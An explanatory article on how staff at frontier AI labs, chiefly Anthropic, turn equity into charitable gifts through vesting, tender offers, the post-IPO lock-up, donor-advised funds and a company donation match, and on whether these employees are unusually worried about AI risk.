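# Safety-motivated staff at frontier AI labs and what they do with their stock

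## How does a lab employee's stock become a charitable gift?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They pay their staff partly in equity, which can be shares, options to buy shares, or stock units that turn into shares later. Some of the staff are safety-motivated, meaning they took or kept the job largely to reduce serious risks from AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Many of its employees now own stock worth far more than they need, and some non-profits that study, test or criticise the labs hope to receive part of it.

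People disagree about what to expect from donors who work at AI labs. Some think they are unusually worried about AI and unusually willing to give. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. Even the Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar, a harsh critic of effective altruism (EA, a movement that urges people to give where evidence and reasoning suggest the most good per dollar), calls the company's staff "very smart and morally motivated" in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Others think people seldom pay for work that would hurt their own holdings. Transformer also quotes a commenter on an EA forum who predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". A donor could be both worried about AI and influenced by their holdings. How much either matters depends partly on who controls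 a share at each point between the job offer and the charity's bank account, and how late its owner can still back out.

### Grant and vesting

An employee's shares begin as a grant, which the company makes when it hires someone or wants to keep them. The grant may be an option, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, or a stock unit, which is a promise to deliver a share later. The form affects the employee's tax bill and therefore how much is left to give. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth manager's guide for Anthropic staff, covers questions such as whether to exercise vested options before a listing and how much liquidity to keep for taxes.

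Vesting is the schedule by which promised stock becomes the employee's own, commonly over four years at American technology companies. Someone who leaves early usually loses whatever has not yet vested. Employees cannot give away unvested stock. They can only say that they intend to. An engineer who promises half her grant to charity in her first week has several years to change her mind, and even after the stock vests, she can keep or sell it instead of donating it.

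### Chances to sell

Stock in a private company has no open market, so vested shares may be worth millions on paper but be hard to turn into cash. Staff usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale of some of their shares at a set price. The company decides whether to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell.

Anthropic held its first large employee share sale, a buyback, in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, which relays a report by The Information, current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at the $61.5 billion valuation from that March's funding round.

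The second sale was much bigger. On 4 February, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described a plan to let staff sell shares at a valuation of at least $350 billion, excluding new money from the funding round then under way. The round closed in mid-February at a $380 billion valuation. Less than two weeks later, according to Transformer, Anthropic opened a tender offer for up to $6 billion of shares. Transformer calls this the first time staff could sell, which overlooks the earlier buyback. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* dates the tender to April, presumably because the sales went through then, and gives the price as $25.91 a share, adjusted for a later ten-for-one split. The sellers included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei, and her husband Holden Karnofsky, who also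 works at the company.

Even so, would-be buyers reportedly had trouble finding employees who wanted to sell. On Protos' split-adjusted prices, 1,000 shares would have fetched about $5,600 in the 2025 buyback and $25,900 in the 2026 tender, and they were worth $83,000 at the IPO price. An employee who sold early to give early would have given a small fraction of what the shares could have provided later. Employees therefore had a good, unselfish reason to wait, but the same reason can justify putting off the gift every year, for as long as they expect the price to keep rising.

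Anthropic filed confidentially for its IPO (initial public offering, the first sale of a company's shares to the public) on 1 June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The S-1, the prospectus that American law requires, became public in late October, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (28 October 2026). Anthropic set the share price on 18 November, and trading began the next day. Existing holders sold only 23.65 million of the 980 million shares in the offering, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, so nearly everyone on the staff now had shares with a public price but had not turned them into cash.

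### The lock-up

A lock-up is the period after a listing in which insiders may not sell or transfer most of their shares. It is meant to keep heavy selling from driving down the price, but it also restricts gifts, which count as transfers. According to an Associated Press report carried by KSL, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. The table follows the prospectus schedule in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, with calendar dates counted from 18 November. The quantities are maximums for all the holders concerned, including outside investors. They were calculated before the offering was enlarged at a late stage, so the final quantities differ slightly.

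| Date | What the lock-up allows |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 316 million shares, held by staff, former staff, consultants and non-founder directors |
| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Four further releases, up to about 1.3 billion shares together |
| After the annual results for 2026 | Up to 1.7 billion shares at once, then five smaller releases |
| After first-quarter results for 2027, or 17 May 2027 if earlier | Up to 3 billion shares; founders may transfer up to 29% of their covered holdings |
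| After third-quarter results for 2027, or 18 November 2027 if earlier | Up to 1.9 billion shares; the general restriction on founders ends |

Mint gives a simpler version of the rule, in which an ordinary employee can sell 10% of their shares on the day of the IPO and another 35% after the first quarterly results. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* also gives the 10% figure. If the 316 million shares in the first row are that 10%, then staff, former staff and the other insiders in the group hold about 3.2 billion shares, worth roughly $260 billion at the IPO price. This is a rough inference from two press accounts.

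After those two openings, most staff can sell only through a 10b5-1 plan, an arrangement under American securities law in which the employee fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in writing ahead of time. Regulators require at least 30 days between the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is extending this to 60 for many employees. At other large technology companies, such plans are mostly for senior executives, and everyone else only has to avoid trading during blackout periods. Anthropic employees on these plans therefore cannot sell on short notice, whether in response to alarming news about the company or to raise cash for a charity.

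Staff could give the proceeds of their first 10%, and some donated shares months before the listing. But a low count of gifts in the winter of 2026–27 would be due more to the lock-up than to a lack of generosity.

### Into the donor-advised fund

Many employees will give by moving shares into a donor-advised fund (DAF) rather than writing a cheque to a charity. A DAF is an account at a charity that receives an irrevocable gift now and pays it out later on the donor's advice. Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy. Donating shares that have gained in value has a considerable tax advantage under American law. The donor can generally pass on the shares' full value and claim a deduction, whereas selling them first would generally mean owing tax on the gain and having less to give.

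A pledge to give stock is only a plan until the shares move into a donor-advised fund (DAF). They then belong to the charity that runs the account, and the donor cannot take them back. The donor still has a say in which organisations get the money and when.

Anthropic adds a strong inducement to take this step. Under its donation match, the company promises to add its own shares to those an employee gives to charity. The terms in circulation are these:

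- An early joiner, in the press usage an employee hired in 2024 or before, gets three shares from the company for each one given, on up to half of the equity grant.
- A later hire gets one share for each one given, on up to a quarter of the grant.
- The co-founders are not eligible.

The S-1 partly confirms and partly corrects this account. Protos quotes the filing's matching plan for staff whose offer letters came on or after 17 May 2024: "the company will donate one non-voting share for each donated share equivalent". Someone who got an offer that June would therefore receive only the 1-to-1 match, despite being an early joiner by the press definition. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, confirms the 3-to-1 match for longer-serving staff and adds that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made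 before 30 September 2026. The caps of a half and a quarter, and the exclusion of the founders, do not appear in the passages that Protos quotes. They come from press reports, staff accounts and Anthropic's recruiting material, so they are slightly less certain.

The difference between the two rates is large. Suppose two employees each have 10,000 vested shares, worth $830,000 at the IPO price, and give as much as the match covers. The early joiner gives 5,000 shares and the company adds 15,000, so charity receives stock worth $1.66 million, twice the value of the entire grant. The later hire gives half as many shares, 2,500, and the company adds 2,500, so charity receives $415,000, a quarter as much.

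An early joiner who keeps a share has $83 before tax, while giving it sends $332 to her chosen causes. The match is therefore a strong reason not to back out if she still cares about those causes. It won't deter someone who has stopped caring about them, because she would never have received the matching money herself.

The company makes its contribution in Class N stock, which has no voting rights. This has happened at least once. Staff donated shares in August 2026, and Anthropic met its obligation in October with about 28 million Class N shares. The employees made their gifts irrevocable before the listing, when the board estimated the share price at about $71. The charities may not be able to spend the money yet. According to the prospectus, shares held by existing shareholders are subject to legal and contractual restrictions, and a DAF that received stock in August is probably an existing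 shareholder.

The match is also separate from the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares. The fund is the company's own philanthropy, and no employee gave up stock for it.

### From the fund to a working charity

Until the DAF pays out, the gift benefits only the account provider and the donor, who gets a tax deduction. The provider has the final legal say over each payment but normally follows the donor's advice. US law sets no general deadline for emptying the account, so a donor can go years without choosing a recipient, or repeatedly switch between causes such as AI safety research and malaria nets. Adam Nash, the chief executive of Daffy, told the Associated Press that he expects people in AI to give more quickly than earlier generations did. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest because Daffy sells these accounts.

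A charity can also refuse a gift. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. Lab staff who want to fund a watchdog like this may therefore be unable to. Once a charity accepts a grant and receives the money, the donor has no further control over it beyond any conditions attached to the grant.

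### OpenAI

OpenAI staff have had more limited opportunities to donate their equity. According to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025), the company ran donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and then none until November 2025, when it emailed eligible current and former employees that they could give vested equity to charity. The round was about 18 months late, and the delay had caused a lot of frustration. Those eligible had only a short time to settle amounts and details, though the company advised them to consult a tax or financial adviser first. Some employees who had received six-figure equity packages in 2019 could by then give millions.

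There is no report of a match. Storyboard18's account relies on unnamed sources, and it mentions Anthropic's match as one reason the delay caused resentment, because the two companies compete for the same people.

OpenAI's stock units had recently sold for about $430 each in a tender offer and were worth about $483 when the donation round opened, so the company had let staff sell before it let them donate again. Staff who wanted to give in the meantime could have sold their stock, paid the tax and donated the rest, but the charity would have received less. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* cites The Information as reporting that Anthropic's buybacks and staff sales, though worth billions, were smaller than comparable arrangements at OpenAI. For about three years OpenAI, not its employees, decided whether staff could donate their stock.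 A thin record of stock donations from that period is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's staff did not want to give.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Staff at the other three labs hold stock in much larger businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and both Alphabet and Meta have been publicly traded for many years. Their employees can sell or give away vested shares without a tender offer on most trading days, outside blackout periods.

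xAI's owner is SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 at $135 a share. Existing shareholders sold nothing in that offering, and most of them then became free to sell in stages, after earnings reports and on fixed dates, much as at Anthropic. The stake of Elon Musk, who runs the company, stays locked for 366 days with no early release.

There is no public evidence that any of the three has an equity match like Anthropic's, and no public count of what their AI staff have given. Such a count would be hard to make, because a DeepMind researcher who puts Alphabet shares into a DAF looks, from outside, like any other Google employee doing the same. Her financial interest also differs from an Anthropic employee's, because the price of her stock depends on search advertising and cloud computing as well as on her own lab's work.

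## Are people who join frontier labs more worried about AI than others are?

The optimistic view of lab donors depends on a selection effect, which is a difference between a group and the public that comes from who enters or stays, not from what the group does to its members. The argument has three premises:

1. People who worry about AI apply to frontier labs more often than similar people who don't.
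2. Some labs prefer to hire them.
3. Those who stay long enough to own a lot of stock, and then give it away, are more worried still.

If all three are true, the gifts will come from people who care more about AI risk than most rich engineers do. There is decent evidence for the first two at Anthropic, at least for its early years, but very little evidence for the third at any lab.

### Who applies

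Anthropic's seven co-founders all came from OpenAI. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they say they left to build a company that put safety first, and the company argues that leading on safety requires building advanced models as well as writing papers. Someone who fears AI and accepts that argument has a reason to apply to a lab.

Some recruits were worried about AI before they joined a lab. Deep Ganguli was at Stanford in May 2020 when he read OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 and began to fear what such models would do to society within five years, according to Tom's Hardware Italia's *Queste nove persone proteggono il mondo dall'IA*. He decided he couldn't just watch from outside, and he now leads Anthropic's societal impacts team. Joe Carlsmith moved to Anthropic from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker with roots in effective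 altruism, and explained the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*.

Career advice also leads worried people to frontier labs. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of the EA movement, has long treated work at a frontier lab as a possible way to reduce AI risk, and it lists safety and security jobs at labs on its job board. It also warns that some lab jobs may do harm by speeding up dangerous capabilities. In 2024 critics within the movement urged it to stop listing OpenAI's jobs because they no longer trusted the company to take safety work seriously, but the charity kept the safety and security roles. Harsher critics say worried people have sped up the AI race by joining labs, because they add talent, make the models more reliable and so easier to sell, and improve the company's reputation. If these critics are right, the advice still brings worried people into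 the labs but doesn't make the industry safer.

Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for, according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He doesn't say how many joined for this reason, and he has an obvious interest in the claim.

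Money is an obvious alternative explanation for why people join frontier labs, since even an engineer who had never thought about AI risk would have had good reason to apply. Fore puts the average employee's stake at more than $40 million at the IPO price, although early hires with very large holdings pull that average up. Base salaries for some senior software engineers run from $350,000 to $850,000 a year.

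### How strong are the ties to effective altruism?

People often point to Anthropic's links with EA as a sign of who works there. Its leaders have many long-standing links. Daniela Amodei has said that her brother Dario was an early fan of GiveWell, an EA-aligned charity evaluator, in about 2007 or 2008, according to *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a critical post on the EA Forum. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan recalls that he and Dario talked as doctoral students about which charities do the most good, KSL reports. Ben Mann, also an Anthropic co-founder, wrote a blog post in 2019 about why he identified as an effective altruist.

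Further down the company there are two counts:

- More than 60 current and former employees have signed the 10% pledge of Giving What We Can, an EA-aligned organisation. Spear's relays this figure from the Financial Times and describes the pledge as covering wealth, but it covers income.
- Nearly 30 employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026. Transformer says this was over twice the number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined.

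Anthropic had about 5,300 employees when it listed. Sixty pledgers would be 1.1% of that number, but some of them have left the company. Anthropic was smaller at the time of the conference. Tom's Hardware Italia gives a headcount of over 2,000 for the previous December, so attendees would be at most about 1.5% of staff. Three of those who registered were recruiters, so part of the delegation was probably there to hire.

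If Anthropic's delegation was more than twice the size of its four rivals' combined, those rivals sent fewer than 15 people, even though together they almost certainly employ more people than Anthropic does. So EA is much more common at Anthropic than at other labs, but still rare in absolute terms.

The counts are probably too low because many people who share the movement's ideas never sign anything. The EA label has also been an embarrassment since Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors, went to prison for fraud. The Amodeis have publicly distanced themselves from EA, and the Forum post accuses the company of playing down the connection.

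EA membership is also a rough proxy for worry about AI. Giving What We Can's chief executive told Spear's that the organisation divides its philanthropy among global health and development, animal welfare, and risks to humanity, which include AI. An employee could keep the pledge for life by donating only to buy malaria nets, so having taken it is much stronger evidence of her willingness to give than of what worries her.

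### What do interviewers ask?

Every Anthropic candidate has a culture interview. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, one applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder version about safety decisions that could reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but no fixed script. Someone on Blind, an anonymous website for employees, wrote that they had answered that they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer.

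In *Effective Altruism's big payday*, Stock (2026) recounts a former employee's memory of an interview in the company's early days. The interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he said yes, though he couldn't tell whether the job depended on it.

These questions are reasonable evidence that Anthropic wants people who put safety ahead of money, but weaker evidence that it hires them. Two former employees told Mills that the stock question was not part of the process in their time, though posts on Blind suggest candidates were getting it in 2025. By then the right answer was easy to guess, and some applicants pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews. Anthropic has not published how many people it turns down at this stage. Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons.

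There is no public report of a similar question at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### What do surveys find?

No published survey gives a figure for a representative sample of frontier lab staff. The closest ones cover AI researchers in general.

Katja Grace and colleagues ran the best-known of these surveys for the research group AI Impacts and published it as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The table below takes the wording and average answers for its extinction question from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes a much smaller survey by the technology site Cybernews.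 SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports the results of a YouGov poll of the American public for Yahoo News.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,489 AI researchers; about a tenth of those contacted took part in the survey | Probability of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 10%, mean 18% |
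| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Probability of an AI-caused catastrophe this century | More than four in ten gave at least 10% |
| YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 American adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% said somewhat or very likely |

In the 2023 survey, researchers in industry and in academia both gave a median of 5%. This is weak evidence against the idea that people in AI companies are more worried than people in universities. But "industry" includes many companies that don't train anything close to a frontier model, and a few hundred worried people at Anthropic or DeepMind would barely change its median.

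The public looks more worried than the researchers do. Most Americans called extinction at least "somewhat likely", a phrase that someone who puts the chance at 5% would probably not use. But verbal answers don't convert precisely into percentages, and telling a pollster that humanity may be doomed requires no sacrifice. Lab staff who moved jobs or cities over the same belief have given better evidence that they mean it. Safety-motivated staff may differ from the public more in how much of their lives they have arranged around the fear than in how high a probability they would name.

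The closest thing to a direct comparison is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which reports on 25 interviews with leading researchers at frontier labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. That difference concerns how fast AI will improve, and someone can expect very fast progress without expecting it to go badly. Expecting such progress also gives people a reason to hold on to their stock.

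Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimates at least a 10% chance of extinction, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, estimates about 50%. Nanda and Irving spoke in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which itself calls the sample unrepresentative, according to SMARTmania. Palisade approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree, and too many came from safety teams.

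The BBC, drawing on different contacts, found several people who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind and were sceptical of warnings about mass death. Some just laughed, according to Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë*. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that there is no real evidence that AI models will inevitably pursue goals that lead to human deaths. Ghaffary's *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* reported that over 1,000 staff across the major AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for a way to slow AI development. This suggests wider concern, but the petition doesn't record how many people saw it and declined to sign.

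Self-selection can produce very worried groups. Researchers asked the audience of a public Harvard event on AI risk a version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Changes to the wording and the two years between the surveys may explain part of the gap, but most of it is probably due to who attends such an event. Lab applicants might differ from other engineers in the same way. A lab could easily find out by asking its staff. Conjecture, a smaller AI company, did so in April 2023 and published the 23 responses in *Conjecture internal survey*. No frontier lab has published anything similar.

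### Who stays

Someone worried about AI has a reason to join a lab only if she also believes that the lab makes things better. Suppose two engineers each put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%. One thinks a careful company at the frontier would bring it down to 15%, and the other thinks one more competitor would push it up to 25%. Only the first has a reason to apply, so only the first ends up with stock to give away. Labs therefore select for confidence in their own strategy as well as concern about AI. This affects where the donations go, because the second engineer would probably have funded different organisations.

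The same filter applies to people who have already joined. Nanda says he would quit if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Jeffrey Ladish, the only person from Anthropic in the Palisade series, left the company because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Jacob Coxon worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026. He said his Anthropic colleagues understood the stakes but believed no one else would act responsibly, so they had to do it themselves, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). Someone who stops believing that loses the main reason to stay.

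People who leave early also leave with less stock. The former employee who agreed to give away two-thirds of his equity resigned before he received any, so he has none to donate. The people who hold the most Anthropic stock are therefore a poor sample of everyone who joined because they were worried about AI, since they are a mix of worried people who kept their confidence in the company and colleagues who were never especially worried and stayed for other reasons.

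Retention figures don't show whether people stay at Anthropic for its mission or for other reasons, such as money. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Google DeepMind kept 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Amodei credits the mission, and says some of his staff wouldn't talk to Mark Zuckerberg when Meta was offering huge pay packages. But DeepMind kept almost as large a share of its hires without Anthropic's reputation, and anyone with unvested shares in a fast-growing company has a good financial reason to stay. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. SignalFire attributed part of Anthropic's appeal to its being the "hot new startup".

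As for giving, nobody has published data on whether the employees who donate are more worried about AI than those who don't.

### Does the job create the worry?

Lab staff could also be more worried than other people because of where they work. They see new models before the public does and spend their days with colleagues who talk about catastrophe. It is also flattering to believe that one's work will decide the future of humanity. Some critics treat the whole idea of AI catastrophe as a product of the industry. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls it a story that AI companies have imposed on everyone else, and others have long dismissed executives' warnings as marketing.

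In the cases we know about, the order of events suggests that worried people join labs, rather than that working at a lab makes people worried. Ganguli was alarmed while still at Stanford, and Mann wrote his post on EA two years before Anthropic existed. But these are prominent people with well-documented lives, and they mostly joined early. Little is known about what later, less prominent employees believed before they joined.

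In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought a lot about extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may spend more time thinking about it. Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said many people at OpenAI had not deeply internalised the stakes, unlike at Anthropic. Either hiring or office culture could explain that difference.

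Colleagues can also influence giving. A commenter on Carlsmith's post described spending a lot of time in 2025 planning taxes and donations and helping colleagues plan theirs. A new hire who had never considered giving away stock might well do so after working with people like this.

Working at a lab can also make people less worried, or at least less willing to act on their worry. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her, because a lab pays her. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged American senators in 2023 to bring in federal licensing and outside audits, but by 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). This shift may reflect politics or competition more than any change in his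 private beliefs.

Whether staff were worried about AI before they joined or became worried at the lab matters to charities hoping for their money. People who arrived worried will probably stay worried after they leave, while those who picked up the fear from colleagues may lose it. While they remain at the lab, the second group is also likely to adopt their colleagues' opinions about which solutions are sensible. The simplest test would be to ask people how worried they are when they accept an offer and again a few years later, but no lab has published such a study.

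### Growth

Whatever was true of Anthropic's first few hundred employees, they are now a small part of the company. Anthropic had roughly 800 staff in spring 2025, more than 2,000 that December and about 5,300 at its listing. The first figure is less well documented than the later ones. (UA.News' *Anthropic asks candidates about shares falling to zero* gives "more than 2,500" for autumn 2026, which looks out of date.) Even if none of the 800 had left, they would have made up only about 15% of the staff at the listing.

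Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of those 800 were safety-motivated and that 10% of the 4,500 people added since are. The number of safety-motivated staff would have more than doubled, from 320 to 770, while their share of the company would have fallen from 40% to under 15%. When people argue about whether Anthropic has changed, often one side is describing the number and the other the share.

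The mix of jobs has changed too. Of more than 600 open positions in autumn 2026, about 120 were in sales and 50 in safety. There is no reason to think that salespeople are unusually worried about AI.

Early joiners' share of the pledged stock is likely to be much larger than their share of the staff. They generally received their stock at far lower valuations, so they tend to hold much more of it, and most of them get the 3-to-1 match.

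## How much stock has been pledged, and what does a pledge prove?

Anthropic employees other than the founders have pledged stock worth about $20 billion at the IPO price, nearly two-thirds of it from early joiners. Headline figures are much larger because they include stock from the founders or the company. The $112 billion in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* is the founders' pledge alone. Many readers saw TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion through summaries such as UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. That estimate excludes the founders' stock, and less than a sixth of it is employees' own stock.

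The table separates the company's match from the staff pledges that trigger it and values everything at $83 a share.

| Pool | Shares | Value | Whose stock it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | About 1.35 billion | $112 billion | The seven co-founders |
| Staff pledges | About 242 million | $20 billion | Other employees |
| Match on staff pledges | Over 550 million | $46 billion | Anthropic |
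| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $70 billion | Anthropic |

The total is about 3 billion shares, worth $248 billion, or about 18% of the company, counting options and unvested stock. Only 8% of that total is stock that ordinary employees would otherwise have kept. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, a Reuters report, gives the figure as "roughly 20%" of the company, which may be rounded or may allow for future pledges.

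### The founders

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei described the founders' pledge as 80% of their wealth. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the S-1 describes it more narrowly, as 80% of their "personal equity in Anthropic". The difference is small for people whose fortunes are almost entirely Anthropic stock, but the S-1 wording leaves open whether the pledge covers the proceeds of shares already sold, such as those the Amodeis sold last spring.

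Sataua valued the pledge at nearly $80 billion, using the price from Anthropic's last private funding round, about $59 a share. The later $112 billion figure is for the same pledge.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holding from the amended prospectus. The holdings range from 241 million to 245 million shares and total 1.70 billion. These figures slightly overstate what the founders own, because they include some options and stock units and, for Dario Amodei, shares he can vote on other people's behalf. Each founder has about $20 billion of stock and would keep about $4 billion after giving away 80%.

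The founders would lose very little power by keeping the pledge. They jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters through a special share, and each founder has a say in how to cast those votes if they keep just 2% of the Class A shares they had at the IPO. A separate trust appoints most of the board, whatever the founders do with their stock.

### The Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund on 18 October. Its 5% stake comes to 846.8 million shares, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

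Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* explains that the fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright, not a charity registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code. Anthropic says this gives it more flexibility. The fund could make large grants to non-profits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The drawback is that the stock is still under Anthropic's control, unlike shares that an employee has put into a donor-advised fund. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's stock for lobbying or political gifts, but it has not yet published governance rules or a timetable for payouts.

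The board can add another 2% of Anthropic's shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline, but it doesn't have to. TechCrunch reports that the baseline is the IPO price. If so, the board could make the first addition at about $124.50 a share. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November.

Anthropic also makes smaller corporate gifts from outside the fund, such as $50 million for non-profits in the San Francisco Bay Area.

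### How much have the staff pledged?

Anthropic has not published a simple count of the shares its staff have pledged, but the reserve of more than 550 million shares for matching pledges made before 30 September gives a way to estimate it. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the limits. If every pledger had the 3-to-1 match, 550 million company shares would correspond to 183 million pledged shares. If every pledger had the 1-to-1 match, they would correspond to 550 million. At $83 a share, staff have therefore pledged somewhere between $15 billion and $46 billion.
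2. Split the reserve. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion and that the match would be about $53 billion, at roughly $95 a share. Those two numbers fit together only if about 84% of the reserve, or 462 million shares, is for early joiners. The other 88 million are for later hires.
3. Divide by the match rates. Early joiners have pledged 462 million divided by 3, which is 154 million shares. Later hires have pledged 88 million. The total is 242 million.
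4. Multiply by the IPO price. At $83, 242 million shares are worth about $20 billion.

The $20 billion estimate uses the same number of shares as TechCrunch's $23 billion but at a lower price, so it is not an independent check on TechCrunch's figure. If TechCrunch has the split wrong, the $20 billion is wrong too, though the true amount would still have to fall within the limits in the first step.

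On these numbers, early joiners account for 64% of the pledged stock. Their match is more generous, so they account for an even larger share of what charities would receive, about $51 billion out of $66 billion. The preferences of the few hundred people who joined when the company was small will probably matter more to charities than those of the thousands who joined later.

On 30 September, Anthropic still owed 28 million matching shares for the August donations, so the reserve may include them, but Protos doesn't say. If the reserve excludes them, staff have committed 9 million to 28 million more shares than estimated, worth $0.8 billion to $2.3 billion, depending on how many of the donors were early joiners.

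Pledges made since September would also raise the total. The total could fall if employees leave early, because they lose any pledged shares that have not vested.

### How much of their stock is that?

Two rough estimates put pledged stock at probably less than a tenth of what the staff own. The lock-up terms suggest that staff, former staff and a few other insiders hold about 3.2 billion shares, and the 242 million pledged shares are 8% of that. Multiplying Fore's average stake of more than $40 million by 5,300 employees gives at least 2.5 billion shares, which would make the pledges at most about 9.5%.

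The stock-based pay in Anthropic's accounts can't be turned into a count of the shares that staff own. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* describes pay that the company had yet to record as an expense, so the total leaves out awards whose cost it had already recorded. Companies also generally value such awards at the share price on the day they grant them.

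Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme, a high rate for a scheme that asks people to give away part of their pay. The share of stock pledged is still small, partly because later hires get no match on anything they pledge beyond a quarter of their grant. Some of the people with the largest holdings may also have pledged little or nothing. Others may intend to give more later without a match, and the reserve would not include those gifts.

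If half of 5,300 people have pledged $20 billion, the average pledge is about $7.6 million. The typical pledge is probably much smaller, because early joiners' stock pulls up the average.

There are no comparable totals for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### What does a matched gift cost the donor?

Suppose an early employee has $10 million of stock and gives half of it. Anthropic adds $15 million, so charities receive $20 million. Her loss is much less than $5 million because she would have owed tax if she had sold the shares.

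Selling $5 million of stock would leave her with about $3.15 million if she lives in California, has owned the shares for more than a year, and received them when they were worth almost nothing. This assumes she pays the top rates on her gain, which are 20% in federal capital gains tax, 3.8% in federal tax on investment income and 13.3% in state tax.

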